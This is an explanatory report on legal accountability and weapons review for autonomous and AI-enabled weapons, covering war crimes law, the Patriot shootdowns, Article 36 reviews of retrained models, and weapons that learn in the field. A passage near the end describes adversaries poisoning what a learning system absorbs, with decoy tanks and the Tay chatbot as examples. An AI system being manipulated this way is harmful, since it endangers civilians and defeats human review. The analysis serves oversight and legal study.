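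Designers who knowingly accept a risk are also responsible for that choice. Oimann objects that many replies of this kind answer a different question, because an engineer can be to blame for a poor design while nobody is to blame for the attack itself. The objection is less convincing for autonomous weapons because, as Oimann also points out, people now make some targeting decisions during development. For example, whoever decides that police carriers count as armoured vehicles is deciding whom to attack.

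A commander who launches a weapon without understanding it is at fault, whatever the weapon then does. For example, a commander is at fault for sending a drone into a blizzard knowing that it has never been tested in snow. A commander who relied on an official approval that wrongly said the drone was safe to use in snow is not at fault, but whoever gave that assurance is, if they were careless. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the chain of command can settle such cases because it already distributes responsibility among its members. This works when at least one member acted badly, but not when every decision was reasonable given what each person knew.

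For that remaining case, Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. This partly meets Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since the person has volunteered. A general who had accepted this responsibility could resign, apologise or face a public inquiry, but a criminal court could not convict the general of intending an attack that nobody intended.

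Each of these replies at least partly explains the case of the drone and the lorry, and most would find somebody at fault. The remaining gap is narrow, covering only unlawful deaths that nobody intended, foresaw or carelessly allowed. Patrick Taylor Smith, whom Oimann cites, correctly points out that human soldiers also cause deaths for which nobody ends up responsible, but that hardly justifies adding more.

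### War crimes and command responsibility

Before anyone can be liable under the laws of war, an investigator has to establish that somebody broke them. If a commander took every feasible precaution and a drone still hit a civilian lorry, the strike may have been lawful. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) finds that states still disagree about what the law requires of people who develop and use these weapons, which makes a breach difficult to identify.

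To prove a war crime, a prosecutor must also prove the accused's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers intentionally directing attacks at civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under its general rule, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events.

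The drone's commander will usually lack the intent or knowledge needed for a conviction. On a flight past ten lorries, the chance of hitting one is about 1%, so the commander neither intends a strike nor knows that one will happen. Over 300 such flights, at least one strike is very likely, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander knew about a particular attack.

Courts disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime conviction. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, it held that reckless attacks on civilians could count as wilful. ICC judges have generally read the Rome Statute as requiring more than recklessness. Bo and colleagues expect unpredictable weapons to reopen this dispute. They also note that failing to take precautions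 is not an international crime, even though taking them seems to be the duty that a careless designer or commander is most likely to neglect. A national court martial can sometimes punish negligence, but usually only by members of the country's own forces.

Command responsibility is often suggested as the answer. A prosecutor must show that:

- people under the commander's effective control committed a crime;
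- the commander knew about it, or at least should have known;
- the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or to have it punished.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot be that subordinate because it cannot commit a crime. The doctrine works well if an operator deliberately sends a drone after refugees and the commander ignores the reports. If the drone hits the refugees because of a fault, no subordinate has committed a crime that the commander could have prevented. Holding a designer responsible this way is even harder, unless the designer also commands the people who misuse the weapon.

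### When helping to build a weapon is complicity

A person who supplies the means for a crime can be guilty of assisting it. In the 2000s, Dutch courts convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. He had not been present at any attack, but the courts found that he knew what the chemical was for.

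The case shows that distance from the battlefield is no defence, and how much a prosecutor must prove. Someone else must have committed a crime, and the help must have contributed to it. International tribunals have generally required the helper to know that the help would assist the crime. The Rome Statute's main provision on assistance also requires the person to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who only wants to finish an update on time doesn't have that purpose, even if a careful engineer would have worried about how the army planned to use it.

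Bo and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear when a developer's acts or omissions would count as taking part in a war crime. One difficulty is that an engineer may finish work years before the war, for an army that has not yet chosen a target.

### What states and makers owe

State responsibility avoids most of these problems because it does not require a guilty individual. A claimant has to prove that conduct broke an international obligation and is attributable to the state. Attribution is usually easy to prove. Armed forces are organs of the state under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, so what they do with AI counts as the state's own act (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique issues here, although it complicates individual responsibility.

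A state's liability can depend on what the people involved knew. The 2001 articles on state responsibility do not themselves require fault, but the obligation in question may. The duty of precaution covers only what is feasible, so a state can argue that no reasonable commander would have foreseen a drone's error. State responsibility therefore still requires a breach, even though it does not require a guilty individual.

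A state's responsibility extends back to design. A state that is party to Additional Protocol I and skips the legal review of a new weapon has broken the Protocol even if the weapon never harms anyone. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, stresses that state and individual responsibility operate side by side, so a state cannot escape its own responsibility by convicting an operator.

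Legal responsibility is hard to enforce. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The United States settled in 1996, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, and no court ruled on who was to blame. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for some harm from autonomous weapons without proof of a war crime.

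Some of the *Vincennes* families had also sued the companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeals court dismissed their case in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because American law did not recognise a duty of care to people against whom force is directed in combat. The Supreme Court had given contractors another defence in 1988, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a case about a Marine who drowned in a helicopter. A contractor is protected from design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

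The government contractor defence fits trained models poorly. The government can specify a helicopter's escape hatch exactly, but it can only specify a model's test scores, and two models with the same scores may misidentify different lorries. Courts would have to decide whether approving a score counts as approving a design.

Other countries have different rules. Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, tells defence manufacturers that courts in several jurisdictions have been willing to question companies and their managers about what they supplied and knew. The advice names no cases and advertises its author's services.

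The table applies these rules to an engineer at a private company who only updated the drone, and assumes that the attack that followed was unlawful. The state would be responsible in every row, and the rule in *Koohi* might block a civil claim in any of them.

| What the engineer did | International criminal law | Would the *Boyle* defence protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Made the drone attack civilian lorries on purpose | Reaches the engineer | No |
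| Knew that a unit would use the update for unlawful attacks | Probably complicity if knowledge is enough, doubtful if the court requires purpose | Unclear |
| Found a dangerous fault and hid it | Depends mainly on whether recklessness is enough | No, because the company gave no warning |
| Labelled ambulances as tanks by mistake | Does not reach the engineer | Only if the product still met approved specifications |
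| Took proper care and could not have found the fault | Does not reach the engineer | Probably |

International law can hold malicious designers responsible for unlawful harm, and possibly reckless ones. An international court is unlikely to hold merely careless designers responsible, though they are probably the most common of the three. Accountability for carelessness would have to come mainly from employers, professional bodies and procurement contracts.

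### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot system classifies what its radar detects and can fire automatically or with a crew's approval. In the Tornado case, the crew decided to fire.

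The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. The system sent the aircraft an electronic query to check whether it was friendly, and received no answer. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and traced the accident to several earlier decisions:

- The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, when they should have been narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.
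- Training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, with too little practice in spotting false alarms.
- The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The codes for one method of identifying friendly aircraft had not been loaded, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed.

The designers had therefore contributed to the mistake by making the classification rule too broad, and the armed forces had contributed through the crew's training and missing equipment. The crew could in principle have waited, and the Tornado's flight path might soon have shown that it was not a missile. But if the symbol had correctly indicated a missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

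American investigators found that Patriot had mistaken the Navy jet for a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If one sortie in 4,500 had looked like a missile, there would have been as many false alarms as real targets. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training.

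There appears to be no public record of any crew member, commander or designer being convicted of a crime for the three deaths, and mistakenly killing allied aircrew is not normally a war crime. But investigators could identify the rule that was too broad, because Patriot followed written rules that people could read. If a trained model had made the same mistake, they might have found only that the Tornado's radar track resembled something in the training data.

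This was a series of identifiable failures more than a responsibility gap, and armed forces chose to treat the failures as lessons. That may be the best way to prevent another accident, because people speak more freely when they don't expect punishment, but it is harder to defend to the families of the dead.

### The moral crumple zone

The Patriot crews might easily have taken the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which responsibility falls on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

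One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information.

An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also found that the software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly to blame, but an operator who is at fault can still be a crumple zone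 if the blame goes no further.

Military law makes it more likely that operators will be blamed for design decisions, because the person who launches an attack is much easier to prosecute than the person who set a threshold two years earlier. Sparrow has the same worry about commanders, who could be punished for things they couldn't control. Requiring a human to approve every strike could make the problem worse, because an operator who gets ten seconds and one symbol on a screen can be blamed for the strike but probably adds little control over it.

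Investigators can ask what the operator could have seen and done in the time available before they ask what the operator did wrong. If a well-trained replacement would probably have made the same decision, the cause lies in the design, the training or the orders.

### What the United Nations draft requires

Section V of the December 2025 draft by the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines." UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists a newer version dated 5 June 2026.

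Under this rule, a commander cannot plead that the drone was responsible. But the rule holds people responsible only for their own decisions about the weapon, not for everything it does, so if every decision was reasonable, nobody is responsible under the rule. A second paragraph requires states to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command. A third recommends understandable controls, instructions and training, which concern the weapon's users more than its builders.

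In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots said that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. That seems right about blaming an individual for a particular strike, but it is too strong as a general claim. A state can be responsible without such control, and launching a weapon that nobody controls may itself be the wrongful act. According to Reuters, Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, while other states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability.

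Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, suggest using the way the law assigns responsibility to work out what limits developers and users need. On that approach, if investigators could never reconstruct why a certain kind of drone attacked, that would be a reason to restrict it before it killed anyone. Section V, however, does not specify any records that investigators could use to attempt that reconstruction.

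### Records that investigators would need

After the drone hits a lorry, investigators first need the exact version that flew, including its parameters, its threshold and its mission limits. They also need to trace that version to its training pictures and labelling instructions. Pump Court Chambers advises manufacturers to log what changes between releases and to supply test evidence with every update. For a drone that learns in the field, somebody would have to save a copy after each change so that investigators could test the version that attacked.

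They also need a flight log like the one Kwik proposes, extended to cover the operator's actions. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists what to log in systems that advise a headquarters: the model and its version, the prompts, any rules that were triggered, human interventions and the results. The paper promotes Wei and Shu's own design and reports no trial of it, but the list is sensible. Without the prompts, for example, nobody could tell whether a bad recommendation came from the model or from how an officer worded the question.

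The former prosecutor Dan Saxon has suggested that such logs might make some crimes easier to prove, since human soldiers don't record what they saw. Oimann replies that tracing causes is not the same as assigning blame. A log can show that an update in May caused the drone to give the lorry a score of 0.97, but not whether anybody did wrong by approving the update.

To determine who is responsible, investigators need records of who approved the update, what test results that person had seen, who had reported problems with lorries, and who had read those reports. These records could prove knowledge or recklessness, or clear an operator whom everyone else would like to blame. They are also the easiest to leave out, because someone has to choose to write down a doubt, whereas a computer can log a score automatically.

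The state under suspicion will usually hold most of this evidence, and its supplier will hold the rest. The United Nations draft requires only internal investigations, so states would not have to show the evidence to outsiders. Depositing a sealed copy with a military court or an independent inspector at each approval would at least make the records harder to lose or rewrite after an attack.

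## When a modified weapon needs a new review

An approval covers the version of a weapon that officials examined. If engineers later retrain the model in an approved drone, somebody has to decide whether lawyers, testers and senior officials must review the drone again. A full review after every change would leave soldiers waiting for updates. But if only large changes need one, a series of small updates could add up to a large change that nobody approved.

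### What a legal review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, an article by two US Army officers, American military lawyers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a category that the law bans. If the weapon passes, they consider what restrictions, training or rules of engagement it needs.

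Many reviews should therefore end in conditional approval. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an uncrewed vehicle armed with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it.

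Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Their description of that use later serves as the baseline for judging whether a modification requires a new review.

A review under Article 36 covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. It should begin when the state starts studying a weapon, although an early review can be brief. A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review rather than rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government.

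### Who has to carry one out

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are parties to the Protocol. Yet Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. States usually keep their reviews confidential, so the real number may be higher, but Buchan thinks many parties probably neglect the duty.

The United States and Israel are the only states outside the Protocol known to conduct reviews. The American practice is older than the Protocol, and the Pentagon continues it as a matter of policy. The US government has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel calls legal reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but it has not said that customary law requires them.

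Buchan argues that even these two states have some legal duty to review weapons. All states must respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law, and Buchan infers that they must check a weapon before they field it. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it does not extend to early study or to other branches of law. The argument is plausible, since a government can hardly keep unlawful weapons out of its arsenal without checking them. But it gives little guidance on how thorough the check must be or when a modified weapon needs a new one.

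### Why AI makes reviews harder

Buchan names four difficulties for reviewers. Engineers may be unable to explain how a model works, in which case a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may be flawed, and the system may keep learning in the field. An enemy may also interfere, for example by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport.

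Buchan would require technical experts to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts cannot, reviewers may limit the system to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control throughout its use, or refuse approval. This standard could be very high. If "explainable" meant that engineers had to account for the score of every picture, the drone would fail, so reviewers would probably have to accept statistical evidence for some of its behaviour. They would then need new evidence after each retraining.

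### Software that recommends targets

Article 36 covers "means" and "methods" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan follows a common definition, under which a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. On this definition, software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate needs no review, but software that helps people find targets does, even if a person makes the final decision.

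Buchan applies this test to three systems that Israel used in its war with Hamas. According to the press and human rights reports that Buchan cites, Lavender marks suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Buchan considers all three means of warfare. Reviewers of Where's Daddy? should warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack, and advise commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present.

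American practice is narrower. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not other means of warfare, so software needs a review only if it is an integral part of a weapon. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome as a single weapon system because an unbroken automated process leads from detecting a missile to intercepting it. In a headquarters where officers choose from a list of recommendations, that process is interrupted. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software either, so an army could retrain a targeting adviser without triggering either kind of weapon review. Another Pentagon directive partly fills the gap by requiring the information systems that the Pentagon buys to comply with the law of armed conflict.

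### How much change makes a weapon new

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not define the word. Buchan thinks an existing weapon becomes new when somebody makes a material change to it, which lawyers have to judge case by case. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel is not a material change, but modifying network-defence software so that it can pursue attackers into their own networks is. A weapon also needs a new review if the state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon itself has not.

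On Buchan's reading, states do not have to review a weapon continuously. Australia's official guide, by contrast, extends legal review of autonomous weapons to the period after they enter service. Buchan's reading fits the word "new" better, but it would not require a new review in Kwik's two cases, in which people learned that an unchanged system was dangerous.

Under Directive 3000.09, an approved autonomous weapon needs another senior review if any of its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets, or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ". The difference must also put the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval, according to the US Department of Defense. The wording of the first approval therefore largely determines how much engineers can change without another review. For example, if the three officials approve a drone "for use against tanks, however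 disguised", they leave engineers much more room than if they approve it for use against tanks with four listed types of camouflage.

A separate testing rule in the directive covers smaller changes. After a weapon's initial operational tests, testers must check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features, using automated tools whenever feasible. They must also identify any new "operating states", such as searching or attacking, and test each new or revised state if the Pentagon's operational test office tells them to. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

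This approach suits conventional software better than trained models. If engineers remove a step in which the drone takes a second look before it attacks, testers can see on a diagram that the drone now moves from searching to attacking by a different route. Retraining the drone's tank recogniser adds no state or route, but it can change how the drone behaves in every state. Testers would have to treat every state as "revised" for the rule to have much effect.

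The U.S. Army has its own rule, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (Army Regulation 27-53, 2019), which also applies to weapons bought off the shelf or through rapid fielding. According to the Lieber Institute, if soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid. The National Security Law Division, a central office of army lawyers, must then conduct a new review.

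Under Clause IV.2 of the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the talks in March, asked states to delete "significant", arguing that the word invited permissive readings. Without it, though, states would have to review even trivial corrections, unless they decided that these had no impact at all.

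Delegates were still arguing about the wording in September. In a United Nations transcript, the chair says the text now uses "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, though "material" does not seem much clearer. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted to keep the provisions on reviewing modified systems. The United Nations recorded Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, as saying that each state would conduct the reviews according to its own obligations and that the text created no new ones. On Turkey's reading, the report the group then adopted does not oblige a state outside the Protocol to review anything.

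### Tyres on tanks

The Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point uses a scenario about disguised tanks to ask when an urgent software update needs a legal review. Lawyers and technical experts discussed the scenario at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, friendly sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives, and somebody has to update the software. The enemy may keep changing its disguises, so the army might have only hours to respond.

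Suppose the drone from the earlier examples starts missing tanks for this reason. Engineers collect 300 pictures of tanks covered in tyres, add them to the training data and have a new model by the next morning. The drone's mission, permitted area and intended targets remain the same. The rules then give different answers:

| Rule | What triggers it | Does the tyre update trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
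| Directive 2311.01, the Pentagon's law of war policy | Any new or modified weapon | Yes, if read literally |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | A substantial difference that falls outside the earlier approval | Depends on what the officials approved |
| Directive 3000.09, testing | Any change after initial operational tests | Yes |
| Army Regulation 27-53 | A substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | Probably not |
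| United Nations draft, clause IV.2 | A significant impact on target identification, selection and engagement, or on effects | Probably |
| Buchan's reading of Article 36 | A material change | Arguable |

The Army's rule and the United Nations draft differ most clearly in this case. Under the Army's rule, a lawyer can say that the drone is still meant to destroy tanks and that a hit will do the same damage as before. Under clause IV.2 of the draft, it matters that the drone now attacks tanks it used to ignore. This is a large change in how it identifies targets, and it is the whole purpose of the update.

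Under Directive 3000.09, the enemy's countermeasure and the model's parameters would count as new, but the missions, environments and targets would not. The three senior officials would need to review the drone again if their approval covered only known types of camouflage. If the drone could attack only tanks that an operator had selected, it would not need the officials' approval at all. In an emergency, the deputy secretary could waive the senior review but not the legal review. The central office of lawyers could therefore still delay an army drone after everyone else had agreed to move quickly.

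The retrained drone might also attack the wrong vehicles. All 300 new pictures show tanks with tyres on them, so the model may learn to treat a pile of tyres as evidence of a tank. The drone could then attack a breakdown lorry or a farm trailer carrying tyres. The Army's rule depends on "anticipated" effects, and nobody would anticipate this one until a test or an attack revealed it. The rule might therefore not require a review, even though a review should look for this kind of mistake.

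Engineers might instead leave the model alone and lower its threshold for attack from 0.95 to 0.70. This would take a minute and change one number, whereas retraining changes all of the model's parameters. But the drone might then hit many more civilian vehicles, because every lorry that scores between 0.70 and 0.95 would become a target. Someone who judged updates by how much of the software had changed would probably worry more about the retraining. Clause IV.2 is better in this respect because it focuses on what the weapon does after the change.

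### How fast the front changes

Evidence from Ukraine supports the claim that armies have to adapt quickly. A Lieber Institute article describes a continuous competition in which each side soon answers the other's innovations with its own. The pace at the front strains American policies on weapon reviews, and both armies are moving towards autonomous weapons. The article argues that the United States should change its procedures before it has to fight this way itself.

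They give no figures for how often either side retrains a targeting model. Some battlefield innovations are new tactics, or hardware such as an antenna, which may raise few legal questions. Ukraine's experience therefore shows that slow procedures are a problem, but the need for an update within hours comes from the invented scenario.

Still, delay could lead to deaths. Suppose the enemy changes its disguise every ten days and the central office takes fourteen days to approve an update. Every approved update would arrive after the enemy had stopped using the disguise it was meant to defeat. With a one-day review, the drone could use each update for nine days. While an update awaits approval, tanks that the drone fails to recognise can kill soldiers and the civilians they are defending. The Lieber Institute calls the centralised process a "single point of failure", which seems fair if one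 office has to handle such requests from the whole army.

The harm from waiting also depends on what the unit can do without the update. A person can usually recognise a tank with tyres on it, so an operator could select targets until the review is finished, unless the enemy is jamming the radio link or there are too few operators. The Lieber Institute names no case in which soldiers died because a legal review delayed an update, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

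### Ways to review updates faster

One Lieber Institute proposal would let a unit's lawyers conduct a preliminary review and send it up the legal chain for final approval as the weapon matures. During peacetime experiments, a brigade's lawyer could draft the review and leave the final version to the central office. In combat, lawyers at more junior levels could receive authority to approve changes, because they would know the front and could answer quickly.

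But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to review AI on the battlefield, or be able to reach experts who do. They may also lack expertise in human rights law and other fields that Article 36 covers. However, most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, thought a legal adviser's advice at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. Even so, a brigade lawyer who had to approve the tyre update overnight would probably be relying on the engineers' word that it worked, while also advising the commander who was waiting for it.

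Delegating reviews to theatre command, which runs operations across a region, seems more promising. The Lieber Institute suggests that the central office could review the basic weapon and the theatre's lawyers could review modifications. A theatre headquarters is large enough to have its own data specialists and test staff, and close enough to know what the enemy is doing. It could also compare updates from several brigades, whereas a brigade lawyer would see only their own brigade's updates.

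A third proposal is a central board that can put urgent cases first, with AI software screening the requests. This would help if the office mainly struggles to decide what to read first, but not much if every request is urgent. The software could also rank a one-number change like the lower threshold as low priority, so someone would need to check its rankings.

Officials could also approve a defined range of changes in advance. For the drone, they might allow engineers to retrain the tank recogniser for new disguises, provided that:

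- the drone still attacks only tanks, in the terrain already approved;
- the threshold stays at 0.95 or higher;
- the new model passes both the old tests and new ones with civilian vehicles that resemble the disguised tanks;
- engineers keep the previous version, so that the unit can go back to it.

The tyre update could then reach the front in hours without a new legal opinion. Directive 3000.09 already leaves room for this because whether it requires a new review depends on the scope of the earlier approval. The approach would fail if officials defined the range of approved changes too loosely, for example as "any retraining that improves performance", which would cover almost everything.

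Advance approval depends heavily on automated regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that worked before. A computer can quickly run a new model on thousands of stored pictures and list every lorry that the model now mistakes for a tank. Pump Court Chambers argues that a state can review an update quickly if the developer supplies this kind of evidence, but may have to repeat the whole review if the system is a black box.

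These tests are fast and cheap, so there is little excuse for skipping them, but they are weakest on whatever is new. If the stored collection contains no lorries carrying tyres, the faulty model will pass. Somebody at the front has to notice which civilian vehicles look like the disguised tanks, photograph them and add them to the test. Stop Killer Robots objects more broadly that even realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. That seems too sweeping, since a failed simulation is useful evidence about a complex weapon too, but it is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety.

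### When small updates add up

A series of small updates can change a weapon completely. For example, officials might approve a drone for attacking tanks. The first update adds tanks covered in tyres to its targets, the second adds tanks under nets, and the third adds armoured lorries that tow guns. The fourth adds ordinary lorries, because the enemy has started using them to tow guns. Each update has a sensible military reason and resembles the one before, but the drone now attacks a type of vehicle that families use to flee.

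Errors can accumulate in the same way. Suppose the approved drone mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a tank, and each update makes this mistake 10% more common. On 30,000 stored pictures of lorries, the first update would raise mistakes from about 30 to 33, and a tester could easily attribute the three extra to chance. After 20 such updates, the error rate would be about 6.7 times the original (1.1²⁰), or about one lorry in 150, although no single update looked alarming.

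Directive 3000.09 should catch gradual changes because its baseline is the weapon that officials approved, not the previous version. But a unit lawyer or engineer who sees one update at a time will naturally compare it with the previous one. Testers can avoid this by keeping a copy of the approved model and running it beside each new one. After 20 updates, they would find that the new model makes about 200 mistakes where the approved one makes 30.

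Comparing test scores would not reveal that the list of targets had grown to include ordinary lorries, since the drone might recognise them very accurately. The central office could require a full review after every tenth update or every six months, whichever came first. Both numbers are arbitrary, and a busy unit might reach its tenth update within weeks. But the unit could keep using the last approved version during the review, and nobody at the front would have to decide that the drone had become a different weapon before a review was required.

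## Systems that change themselves, and how such change can be limited

Engineers who retrain a drone know they have changed it, so they can ask for a review before it flies again. When a drone learns in the field, there is no such opportunity for review unless its designers build one in. Otherwise, lawyers may not examine the change until after the drone has acted on it in an attack.

### How a weapon could learn in the field

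A model can learn in the field using the same arithmetic as in ordinary training, but only if the program has a correct answer to compare with the model's score. People supplied those answers before fielding by labelling pictures, but nobody labels the vehicles a drone encounters while flying over a road.

In some tasks, a system can observe the results of its own actions and learn from them. A gun that fires at a fast boat can detect where its shots land and learn to aim further ahead. A jammer can transmit a signal, check whether the enemy's radio has gone quiet, and try something else if it hasn't. In both cases the feedback comes within seconds and is usually clear.

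Recognising targets is much harder to learn this way. A drone that destroys a vehicle records an explosion, which does not prove that the vehicle was a tank, and a drone that explodes on impact learns nothing. An operator could label the targets, but only while the radio link works. Without it, the drone could treat its own confident answers as correct. Suppose it gives a farm lorry carrying tyres a score of 0.96 for "tank". If it accepts that label, the error is −ln 0.96, or about 0.04, and training reduces this by pushing the score higher. The next such lorry might score 0.97, and the drone's log would show a lower error, which would look like progress even though the drone had become more confident in a mistake.

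An enemy can also manipulate what a system learns. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of releasing it, because users had got it to post racist messages. An army that knew how a drone learned could drive decoy tanks past it for a week to train it to ignore them, then send real tanks.

### What armed forces want and what they have

The main attraction of a weapon that changes itself is that it could adapt when nobody can reach it. If the enemy covers its tanks with tyres and jams the radio, engineers can't collect new pictures from the drone or send it a new model. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail. But it warns that today's models are also most dangerous in those conditions, partly because no person is there to step in. The same warning applies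 to learning, since nobody can check whether what a drone has learned is right while its link is down.

Some adaptation is routine. For decades, radars have adjusted their own detection thresholds to match the background noise they measure, so that rain or rough seas do not fill the screen with false alarms. This changes one number according to a rule that engineers wrote, without retraining a model. Researchers have gone further in experiments. In the 2000s, NASA flew an F-15 with a neural network that adjusted the flight controls to compensate for simulated damage. From about 2010, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on equipment that would learn to jam unfamiliar signals during a battle.

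No government appears to have publicly confirmed fielding a weapon that retrains its own target recogniser. Governments keep such details secret, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that no such weapons exist. The shortage of reliable labels for retraining is a better reason to think that they are rare or do not exist. For now, the rules on these weapons mostly address a future possibility.

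### Whether reviews after deployment are lawful

*Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023), a paper in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, likewise treats this kind of learning as a possible feature of future weapons. It considers the popular proposal to review such weapons repeatedly after deployment. The proposal is appealing because reviewers would otherwise have to anticipate, before deployment, everything the weapon might meet, every change it might make in response, and whether each change would be lawful. For most learning systems, that is probably impossible.

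Article 36 requires a review during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. This is difficult to apply to a weapon that keeps learning while in use. If a drone learns a new way to attack on Monday and lawyers don't examine it until Friday, the drone may have been using it for four days without review.

According to the paper, later reviews are lawful if reviewers assess both what the weapon does now and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review, and are confident that it will not go beyond that. How soon the next review must take place therefore depends on how much the weapon can learn. For example, if reviewers have approved any threshold between 0.90 and 0.95, and a drone starts at 0.95 and can lower the threshold by at most 0.01 per flight, they must review it again after five flights. At four flights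 a day, the drone would need a review almost every day, and a hundred drones that learn separately would need a hundred reviews in the same period.

This calculation is easy because it involves a single number. Engineers can limit changes to a recogniser's parameters without knowing how much those changes will affect its behaviour. The legal argument seems right, but reviewers could rarely be as confident as it requires about a drone that retrains its recogniser in flight.

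The paper also distinguishes learning to do the same thing better from learning to do something new. A weapon that learns to aim ahead of a moving target is still locating and shooting targets, and needs no new review as long as the improvement does not raise the risk of unlawful harm. If the weapon learns to attack closer to civilians than the first review assumed, it needs a new review, even if it now hits more of its intended targets. Without the condition about risk, almost any dangerous change could pass as an improvement in efficiency.

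### Three rules for self-modification

In 2018 China gave the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons a list of five characteristics of the weapons it wanted the talks to address. One was "evolution", which means that a device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. The other four were lethality, the absence of human control throughout a task, the impossibility of stopping the weapon, and indiscriminate effects. If a weapon must have all five, the definition excludes a learning weapon that can be switched off.

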